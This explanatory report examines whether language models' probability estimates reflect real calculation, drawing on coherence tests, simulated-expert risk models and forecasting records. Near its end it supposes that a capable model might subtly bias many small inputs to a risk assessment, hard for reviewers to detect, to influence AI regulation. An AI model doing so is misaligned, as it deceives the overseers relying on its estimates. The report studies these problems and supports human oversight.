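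With ten imagined cases and β = 1, an underlying 30% becomes 33%, 20% becomes 25%, and 50% stays the same. If these are the probabilities in the second sum, the underlying values give 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0, but the answers give 0.33 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0.08. The person's underlying probabilities are coherent, and the incoherence comes from adjusting each one separately. The same adjustment would severely distort small risks, turning 1.5% into 9.6%.

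The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most near 50%, and the models' answers did. But a rival theory, in which people make random errors when counting the imagined cases, fits the results equally well. Zhu and Griffiths prefer their own theory because other researchers have argued that predicting the next word involves a form of Bayesian inference. They told the models to reply with only a number, so their results describe quick impressions rather than calculations. The larger models were more coherent, but none was perfectly coherent.

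### Betting against a forecaster

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when someone could make a set of bets against it, called a Dutch book, that profits whatever happens. The size of the guaranteed profit can therefore be used to measure incoherence before the outcomes are known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks on this idea. They asked models related questions separately and calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning under a standard betting rule. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is:

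V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When p and q add up to 1, the expression in parentheses is also 1 and the profit is zero. Answers of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as their threshold for failure. Answers of 1.5% and 88.5% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but give a profit of about 0.05. The measure is therefore stricter for small risks, where a ten-point error matters more.

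OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites. It also failed on 56% of pairs in which the second question only reworded the first. Much of its incoherence may therefore have come from unstable answers rather than trouble with negation.

More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but this depended on the consistency check. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average inconsistency and its Brier score. A positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

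| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A or B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check, which is like the bill example, correlated most strongly with accuracy. Part of the correlation exists because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts passed the targeted checks more often but did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass several of the checks.

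In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 newer models on stock prices. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked about 14 overlapping ranges in separate conversations, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. At these prices, a trader could spend 78.33 cents on two tickets, one paying $1 for a small fall and the other $1 for a small rise. The trader could then sell a $1 ticket on a small move in either direction for 81.67 cents. The payouts would cancel, so the trader would keep 3.34 cents whatever happened, or 1.1 cents per dollar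 across the three $1 bets.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much. Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91, but models with nearly equal accuracy could differ greatly in coherence.

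Andrews and Sarkar also told GPT-OSS-120B to count how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, use those proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment. This made its answers much less coherent. Giving the model the finished counts made them somewhat more coherent. Proportions from one correct count are always coherent, so the model probably miscounted on some questions or adjusted the proportions differently from one question to the next. Telling a model to use a method therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer follows from that method.

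### Noise and unreliable measurements

Models can also give different answers to the same question by chance. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how much incoherence this would cause. They compared Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B. Each of 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three. The models estimated the chance that a label was correct and, separately, the chance that it was not.

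| Source of the probability | Average distance from 100% | Average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 5.4 points too high |
| Qwen, stated probability | 12.2 points | 5.4 points too high |
| Qwen, token probability | 29.3 points | 26.4 points too low |

The researchers put every question to Jev twice and found that its random variation would produce a gap of about 1.3 points, but the actual gap was five times as large. Jev's probabilities for the three labels also added up to 114% on average. Random variation explains little in the stock experiment either, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

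Qwen's two rows show opposite errors from the same model. Its token probabilities showed it rejecting both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its stated probabilities more often leaned toward accepting both. Incoherence may therefore come partly from how researchers obtain a probability. Written reasoning might also have made Qwen's probabilities more coherent, but Li and colleagues had turned it off.

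A test can also make a model look better than it is. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a 30B Qwen model two-step questions. Supplying the answer to the first step can't make a question harder, so it shouldn't lower the model's confidence. The model's stated confidence broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, but it was close to 1.0 for almost everything, and 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 satisfies the multiplication rule whatever the questions are. Confidence measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed broke the rule 31% of the time. Risk estimates can fail similarly when they don't rise with the difficulty of a task.

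Some newer models do much better on simple rules. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about which candidate would win various states in the 2020 US election, which people had answered before the vote. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation almost always added up to 100%. It sometimes rated two wins together as likelier than one of them alone, but never as likelier than each of them, as people did. According to Jhang, 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke a rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. However, GPT-5 may have known the election results, which would make it easier to give coherent probabilities.

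Even a large and stable inconsistency between conversations doesn't prove that a calculation was just for show. A model might estimate the risk of a power failure in one conversation and the chance of avoiding one in another, using different factors each time. The two results could add up to 105% even if each calculation produced its number.

### Asking for several estimates

A user might hope for a better number by asking the model for several estimates and averaging them. Jhang tested this by having models give five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records the birds he sees, and asked for the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, GPT-6.1 Sol said 2%. In a separate conversation, it gave these five estimates:

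| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The model wrote all five estimates in one response, so they aren't independent. It may have started from 2% and spread the other estimates around it. The weighted average, 1.925%, may therefore be no more carefully derived than "2%", even though it looks more precise.

On problems with a known answer, models were less accurate when asked to weight their estimates. Their average error was 2.75 percentage points larger than when they gave five estimates without weights. The weighting itself accounts for little of this difference, because replacing the weighted average with a simple one changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates the models wrote.

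### From words to numbers and back

A model may also turn an impression such as "unlikely" into a percentage. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared their answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. A reader who sees a model write "side effects are unlikely" may therefore infer a smaller risk than the percentage the model would have given.

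The researchers also gave each model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a new conversation what number that word or phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0 and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Llama 3 8B did worse than a model that always answered 50, which would be off by 25 points on average.

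A model that uses a limited set of phrases has to round, so some error is unavoidable. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, and even rounding perfectly to 15 evenly spaced values would leave an average error of 1.7 points. An error of 4.5 points hardly matters for a 50% risk, but it is three times the size of a 1.5% risk. If a model reaches its number by first choosing a word, the word is too imprecise to separate 1.5% from 3%.

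Asking the models to explain their numbers usually made each model more consistent with itself, but it also increased disagreement between models. In a few cases the explanation was badly wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely someone was to type the exact text of the prompt.

### Right in the calculation, wrong in the answer

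A model can calculate the right probabilities and still write an answer that conflicts with them. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues) gave models the same information in a multiple-choice question about a probability and in an unfinished text where the model had to fill in the outcome. For the unfinished text, the researchers recorded the token probability of each possible outcome.

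In one example, Sam works at a hospital where 18% of staff work in surgical wards. Of those staff, 8% have burnout and 13% have anxiety. Of the rest, 16% have burnout and 10% have anxiety. Sam's chance of burnout is therefore 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.56%, and the chance of anxiety, calculated the same way, is 10.54%. When asked for the chance of anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option, 11%, with a token probability of 99.96%.

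The researchers then began a reply naming the condition Sam was most likely to suffer from, stopped just before the name, and let the model continue. The model gave "anxiety" a token probability of 99.08%. After writing that word, it correctly calculated probabilities of 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely.

Anyone can spot this rationalization because the model's own numbers contradict its conclusion. If the model had been free to choose the rates, it could have picked ones that supported a diagnosis of anxiety, and the text would have looked fine. But the researchers made the model name a diagnosis before calculating, so the example doesn't show what it would have done on its own.

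The ten models that Mondal and colleagues tested often favored an unlikely outcome when completing the unfinished texts, even though they answered the matching questions correctly. The researchers expect token probabilities to match the chances of the outcomes, which makes sense for a text that ends just before a die lands but less sense for the text about Sam. A model that identified burnout as the most likely diagnosis should write "burnout" almost every time, not 15% of the time. Llama chose the wrong word, but its 99% probability of writing "anxiety" does not mean that it estimated Sam's chance of having anxiety at 99%.

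### Irrelevant details

If a calculation produced a probability, details that don't enter the calculation shouldn't change it. In a small informal test, GPT-4o estimated the chance that people would solve AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) before 2040. Asking it to reassure its audience raised the estimate by nearly 30%. When the tester repeated the question within a conversation, its answers began to include invented Bayesian justifications. The test is only anecdotal evidence, because it used one question, with eight conversations for each version of the prompt.

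Andrews and Sarkar ran a much larger test with their stock questions. They added a short personal note to the prompt and repeated all 14 questions for 100 combinations of stock and date. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, including notes about having coffee that morning and about the user's phone battery being at 70%. Incoherence increased most when the user felt optimistic, or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Irrelevant details could make the model about ten times as incoherent.

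For example, suppose a model would otherwise give 20% to an event and 80% to its negation, and the note's mention of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%. The answers become 25% and 79%, which add up to 104%.

This experiment measured whether the answers were consistent with each other, not how far they moved. If a request for reassurance lowered a model's estimate of a risk from 10% to 5% and raised its estimate of safety from 90% to 95%, the answers would still add up to 100% and pass the check. Jhang measured such shifts more directly by comparing answers to differently framed versions of the same problem. Asking for weighted estimates widened the gap between those answers by 3.88 percentage points. Jhang also warns that models with nearly perfect arithmetic can still respond to irrelevant context.

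### Coherent rationalizations

GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 stock questions in one prompt. The remaining incoherence was about what rounding would cause. Because the prompt contained all the related questions, the model could make each answer fit the others.

The 14 questions covered four basic ranges and ten combinations of them. A model could guess the four basic probabilities and add the relevant ones to get the other ten. Calculation would then produce those ten numbers, but from four guesses. The model could also guess a combined figure and divide it among the basic ranges. Either method would give perfectly coherent answers.

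Coherent probabilities can still be uninformative. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3, without reading the item. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book against that forecaster, but anyone who bet on a different outcome would almost certainly win.

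## What happens when model-generated numbers enter a risk assessment?

In the stock experiment, a model could guess four basic probabilities and calculate ten others from them. Risk assessments often have this structure on a larger scale. Analysts write a formula, fill it with dozens of estimates and have software calculate the total. The software actually runs this calculation, so the total depends on the inputs. But the inputs may still be judgments, and some analysts now get them from language models.

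### Losses from AI-assisted cybercrime

In December 2025, SaferAI and its collaborators published models of the economic damage that criminals and states could do with AI's help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to be able to claim with 90% confidence, for example, that annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI passes a certain test score. They argue that a predicted tenfold increase is easier to prove wrong than a "significant" one, because anyone can check it against later losses.

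*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario, it multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. For example, if 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $250,000, the expected annual loss is 10 × 200 × 0.02 × $250,000 = $10 million.

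The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and fails if any of them fails. Murray and colleagues represent the steps as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Each step depends on the step before it and on how capable the attackers' AI is. For three steps, the rule is:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2)

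If these probabilities are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. When attackers can try two independent ways to complete a step, the network calculates the probability that at least one works as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If the two ways work 40% and 50% of the time, that probability is 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.70.

The researchers estimated the baseline, in which attackers get no real help from AI, from past incidents and reports, and experts checked the figures. No such record exists for attackers with advanced AI, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way to collect numerical judgments from experts. They described a task from a cybersecurity test and asked what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one.

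Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The scenario had ten factors with five test tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated everything again.

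Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They prompted the model to break the test task into parts, judge how hard they were, write an initial estimate with a range, consider what that range implied, and then give final numbers. One human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values. In eight of the nine scenarios, the model supplied all the estimates of how AI would change the factors.

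Software then combines the inputs by Monte Carlo simulation, as in the climate models. It fits a curve to each best guess and range. For each run, it picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves. This keeps a pessimist's estimates together instead of mixing them with an optimist's.

### Human and simulated experts compared

The ransomware scenario is the only one with estimates from both human experts and the model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the software combined the estimates, the human experts' inputs produced a much larger rise in total risk than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

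These results are consistent with each other because the factors multiply. If just two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 times its original value, a reduction by a factor of about 11.

The close agreement on probabilities is also less impressive because both groups started from the same baseline and a probability cannot exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, even a perfect AI can raise that rate by only two-thirds. The number of attackers has no such limit, so estimators who disagree about AI can differ much more on that number.

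Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and the human experts' answers had problems too. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every test task, although an AI that can solve harder tasks should help attackers more.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed more with the group, as they should if they recognized that they might be wrong. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts barely adjusted their ranges. The model did slightly worse on this test than the human experts.

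The model's estimates sometimes fell as the test task became harder. They should not have, because the prompt stated that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The model may have responded to how closely a task resembled the step it was estimating. Murray and colleagues suggest that it may also have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than they did when ranking them. They add that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates. As with the 14 stock questions, seeing related questions together makes it easier to give consistent answers, whether or not they are right.

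The five personas also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. Their agreement may be real, but they all ran on the same model, so they are not five independent experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An analyst therefore learns little about how uncertain an estimate is from agreement among five personas on one model.

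### How small errors compound

Suppose a risk model multiplies ten factors and each estimate is 6% too low. The product is 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 of the true value, or 46% too low. A reviewer looking for implausible values probably wouldn't object to any of the ten, since an estimate of 0.47 looks as reasonable as a true value of 0.50.

Errors compound this badly only when they are in the same direction. If each factor were equally likely to be 6% too high or 6% too low, the errors would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by about 20%. Errors are more likely to be in the same direction when one model supplies every input, because a tendency toward caution or alarm can affect all of them.

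*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. Most risk models treat their factors as independent, but an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. The number of pairs that might be related grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Murray and colleagues account for some of these relationships by making the steps depend on the AI's test score. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data is scarce, adding detail may only give a false sense of accuracy.

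The width of a range can also change the total, even if the most likely value stays the same. For quantities, the software uses a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the most likely number of attackers at baseline is 10, with a range from 4 to 76. The mean is (4 + 40 + 76) / 6 = 20. If a model estimates that AI would raise the most likely number to 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the mean is (8 + 44 + 14) / 6 = 11. The number that enters the calculation falls from 20 to 11, even though the most likely value rose by 10%.

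In two of the nine scenarios in the published results, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculated loss was lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI at all. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The model wrote that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, and it made small reductions to several factors, which multiplied into a large one. It also often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the means further. Because part of the drop came from the shape of the ranges, the lower totals alone don't show that AI makes espionage less harmful.

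Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. But errors that affect some factors more than others can distort those answers too.

Suppose human experts think AI would triple the number of attackers and raise the chance of success by half. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues measure each one's contribution by the logarithm of its increase. The logarithms are 1.10 for attackers and 0.41 for success, so attackers account for 73% of the rise in risk. If a model's estimate is the same for success but 60% lower for the number of attackers, that number rises to only 1.2 times its original level. The logarithm of that increase is 0.18, so attackers account for 31% of the rise in risk. Someone using the model's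 estimates to decide where to spend money on defense would conclude that the chance of success contributes more.

Dividing the question into fewer parts might work better. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about this approach on the forum LessWrong, guessed that experts would do better if researchers described the AI and asked directly for the annual risk. Jakub Krys, who worked on the cyber-risk models, replied that experts in the project's workshops had favored narrower questions. He treated the reliability of a total built from many narrow estimates as a separate issue. An expert may find it easier to estimate one step than a whole year's losses and still produce a worse total after ten multiplications.

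Dividing the question into parts makes errors and disagreements easier to locate, as titotal's critique of the timeline forecast showed. Lorenz and Fritz found a serious misunderstanding this way.

### Tracing the inputs

Lorenz and Fritz used the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a quantity separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. In their study, a model played all five experts and the mediator who wrote the summary. Fritz had also worked on the original cyber-risk report.

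One question was about the average ransom. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims paid, and those who paid gave $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. If a risk model then multiplied this figure by the payment rate, it would count the 30% twice and make the expected payment less than a third of what it should be.

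The multiplication appears to have produced these estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who paid, every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

The rationales given with the original estimates did not always include this multiplication. One GPT-5.1 expert's rationale gave the $165,000 figure and how it related to the payment rate. Claude Opus 4.1's rationales mentioned only things like "modest increases", and the multiplication appeared only in the model's written reasoning. An analyst who read only these rationales would have seen an estimate about a third as large as the human one, with no explanation for the difference.

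The revision round then made one panel worse. Only one Opus 4.1 expert had answered the question the researchers intended, with an estimate of $575,000. The mediator reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one estimate was much higher. That expert's estimate then fell to $275,000, and its explanation was "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The change was based on the other answers rather than on any evidence about ransoms. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its estimate, and its response correctly suggested that the others had factored in the chance of payment.

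For other inputs, even the full text did not explain the number. The table shows the panels' median estimates for attackers whose AI could solve the hardest test task. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| Quantity | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
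| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

The choice of model therefore changes the number of attempts by a factor of 19, before anyone estimates how many succeed. A simple rule can't correct for this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, while Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

Both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, about equally often. But "law enforcement will limit the number of groups" is compatible with both 27 groups and 175. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort 1,862 rationales, from people and models, by 11 patterns of reasoning. Once the panel and the question were taken into account, these patterns explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates. The people's reasons may have been sincere, and both panels' reasons may have been relevant, but they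 did not determine the size of the estimates.

### A score for surgical risk

In the cybercrime models, software at least runs the outer calculation. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where it was unclear whether software did even that. The University of York researchers, advised by a hospital doctor, built a prototype in which language models assess a patient's risks before surgery. One model acts as the anesthetist and writes a brief on the main risks. Others act as specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own. Another model, the adjudicator, scores how well the anesthetist's brief agrees with each specialist's.

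The score is a weighted sum of five sub-scores, each from 0 to 1:

| Sub-score | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the specialist's risks | 30 | 0.80 |
| Critical items | 30 | 1.00 |
| Correctness and specificity | 20 | 0.90 |
| Order of priority | 10 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on actions | 10 | 0.90 |

The invented example values give 24 + 30 + 18 + 8 + 9 = 89. The prototype grades scores from 70 to 89 as medium agreement and scores of 90 or more as high. If the anesthetist's brief misses a major critical item, the score cannot exceed 69, and a person must review the case.

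Clegg and colleagues found that the adjudicator's sub-scores involved less calculation than their format suggests. The model's explanation defined coverage as the number of matched risks divided by the specialist's total, but its prompt did not contain that formula. The model was prompted for the percentage of the specialist's "salient" risks that the anesthetist's brief also captured, allowing for synonyms. If the specialist lists ten risks and the anesthetist's brief includes eight of them, the formula gives 0.80. But if the model treats one matched risk and one missed risk as not salient, it could report 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers also had no evidence that the model calculated the score by division rather than generating a plausible number.

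The researchers' description of coverage is also ambiguous. They call it a Jaccard index, which normally means the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. If the anesthetist lists 14 risks, eight of which match the specialist's ten, the Jaccard index is 8/16, or 0.50. Switching between the two formulas changes the overall score by nine points.

When scoring correctness, the adjudicator had to "penalise" inaccurate claims, but the prompt didn't specify by how much. In the example, a penalty of 0.10 gives a correctness score of 0.90 and a total of 89, which is medium agreement. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 raises the correctness score to 0.95 and the total to 90, which is high agreement. The grade here therefore depends on the adjudicator's choice of penalty, even if the weighted sum is calculated correctly.

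A high score also doesn't mean that the patient is safe. Someone who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels routinely used during anesthesia. If the anesthetist's brief and the specialist's brief both leave this out, they can still agree on everything else and score high.

Clegg and colleagues conclude that a model's explanation of its score is not evidence of how it produced the score. They ask for explicit rules for the size of each measure, traceable evidence, and calculations done by an external tool or program. A reader could then check whether 8 had been divided by 10, but the 8 itself could still be wrong, because a model would still have to judge whether "arterial oxygen saturation" and "SpO₂" refer to the same thing, as they do. The prototype was for an imaginary clinic, and the researchers did not measure how often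 it made mistakes, so it illustrates these problems without showing how common they are.

### Security ratings by models and professionals

Some assessments skip the outer calculation and use a direct rating of risk. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) gave five models and 50 technology and security professionals the same 18 descriptions of a company's security practices and asked them to rate the risk of each from 0 to 10. In one description, the company had listed about 85% of its software in an inventory. The professionals rated this 5.5 on average, while the models' ratings ranged from 3.2 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 5.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

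Across all 18 descriptions, the models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' averaged 3.60. Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings, averaging 3.87. The models and professionals still largely agreed about which practices were riskier, with a correlation of 0.81.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. The experiment shows that the models gave lower ratings than the professionals, but not that those ratings were too low, since the company was fictional and there were no real attacks to check them against. The professionals also disagreed widely with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.44, larger than the 1.66-point gap between their average and the models' average.

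The ratings may be good enough to decide which practices to inspect first, because that depends mostly on their order. They would be much less suitable for multiplying with other numbers. Halving every rating would leave the correlation at 0.81 but would also halve any total calculated by multiplying by a rating.

### The case for and against simulated experts

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risks. Several co-authors of the report, including Murray, had also worked on the cybercrime models. The main argument for simulated experts was that few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and their time is expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. The model runs in their paper cost about $530 in total.

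Human panels are also an uncertain standard. Lorenz and Fritz compared their results with an earlier study in which two groups of experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed with AI's help. The two groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0.

The strongest evidence for simulated experts comes from questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity tests, hid one AI system's result at a time, and asked simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' results. With GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 as the experts, the correlation between estimates and actual results was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the models' accuracy, because on the one test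 they might have seen in training, their errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the results without any context.

However, these questions are easier than the ones in a risk model, because the answers lie between 0% and 100% and the prompt contains the results of similar systems. No comparable results exist for the number of criminal groups that would use a more capable AI, which is the estimate the models disagreed on most. The simulated experts' ranges also contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

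Another advantage is that researchers can repeat the procedure when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. They added recent measurements, which were close to the earlier trend, and GPT-5.1's median estimate for the year 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. Lowering the estimate is sensible because the measurements showed no sharp acceleration. But no formula links a few years of measurements to a 20% reduction in the estimate for 2300, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right.

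The workshop's participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field, partly because catastrophic AI risks have no known outcomes to check estimates against. A model's estimates that agree with those of human experts may share the experts' mistakes, and a model's estimates also reflect what its training data covered well. Policymakers may trust a number less if a model produced it, even when it is as accurate as an expert's. Jackson and colleagues therefore favor combining simulated experts with human oversight.

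They also describe a circularity in using language models to estimate the dangers of language models. A more capable model might recognize that its answers will affect how people regulate AI, and its estimates might shift as a result. Human reviewers would probably notice if it cut one factor by 90%, but they would have much more trouble noticing if it lowered ten factors by 6% each.

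## Does the derivation matter if the number is accurate?

Nobody would need to inspect a model's ten factors if its totals had proved right often enough. Most people can't say how forecasters calculate a 30% chance of rain, but they plan around it because such forecasts are well calibrated.

If only accuracy matters, a derivation is useful only as a sign that the number is good, and a long record of accurate predictions is a better sign. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, so he collected checkable predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Harford adds that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that scoring their predictions is a way to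 get past this.

### The record of AI forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best bots' average score against the Pros in each season. The score is logarithmic, and zero means the two teams did equally well. The last column shows what the score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance.

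| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Bots' forecast when the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

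In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup, a seasonal contest between people and machines, has only about fifty questions, and Alexander warns in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part in any such result.

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems, so both groups are far below a perfect score. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each event in a series, all of which then happened, would also score 68.9.

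In some fields, a track record builds up quickly. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared company earnings predictions from the startup Samaya with those of Wall Street analysts, and Samaya won 40 times out of 50. If each side had an even chance of winning each time, Samaya would do this well in about one of every 84,000 such tests. The real odds are somewhat less extreme because companies' earnings tend to rise and fall together, but a few more quarters of results would settle whether Samaya's predictions are more accurate.

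Only the best systems have these records. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the top ten. Someone who asks a chatbot about a hospital's backup power isn't using one of those ten.

The records also don't show whether the bots' reasoning produced their numbers. Metaculus prompts its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not occur before giving a probability. Even if a bot follows those instructions, its number could already be fixed at the start, as seems to happen with some forecasting models.

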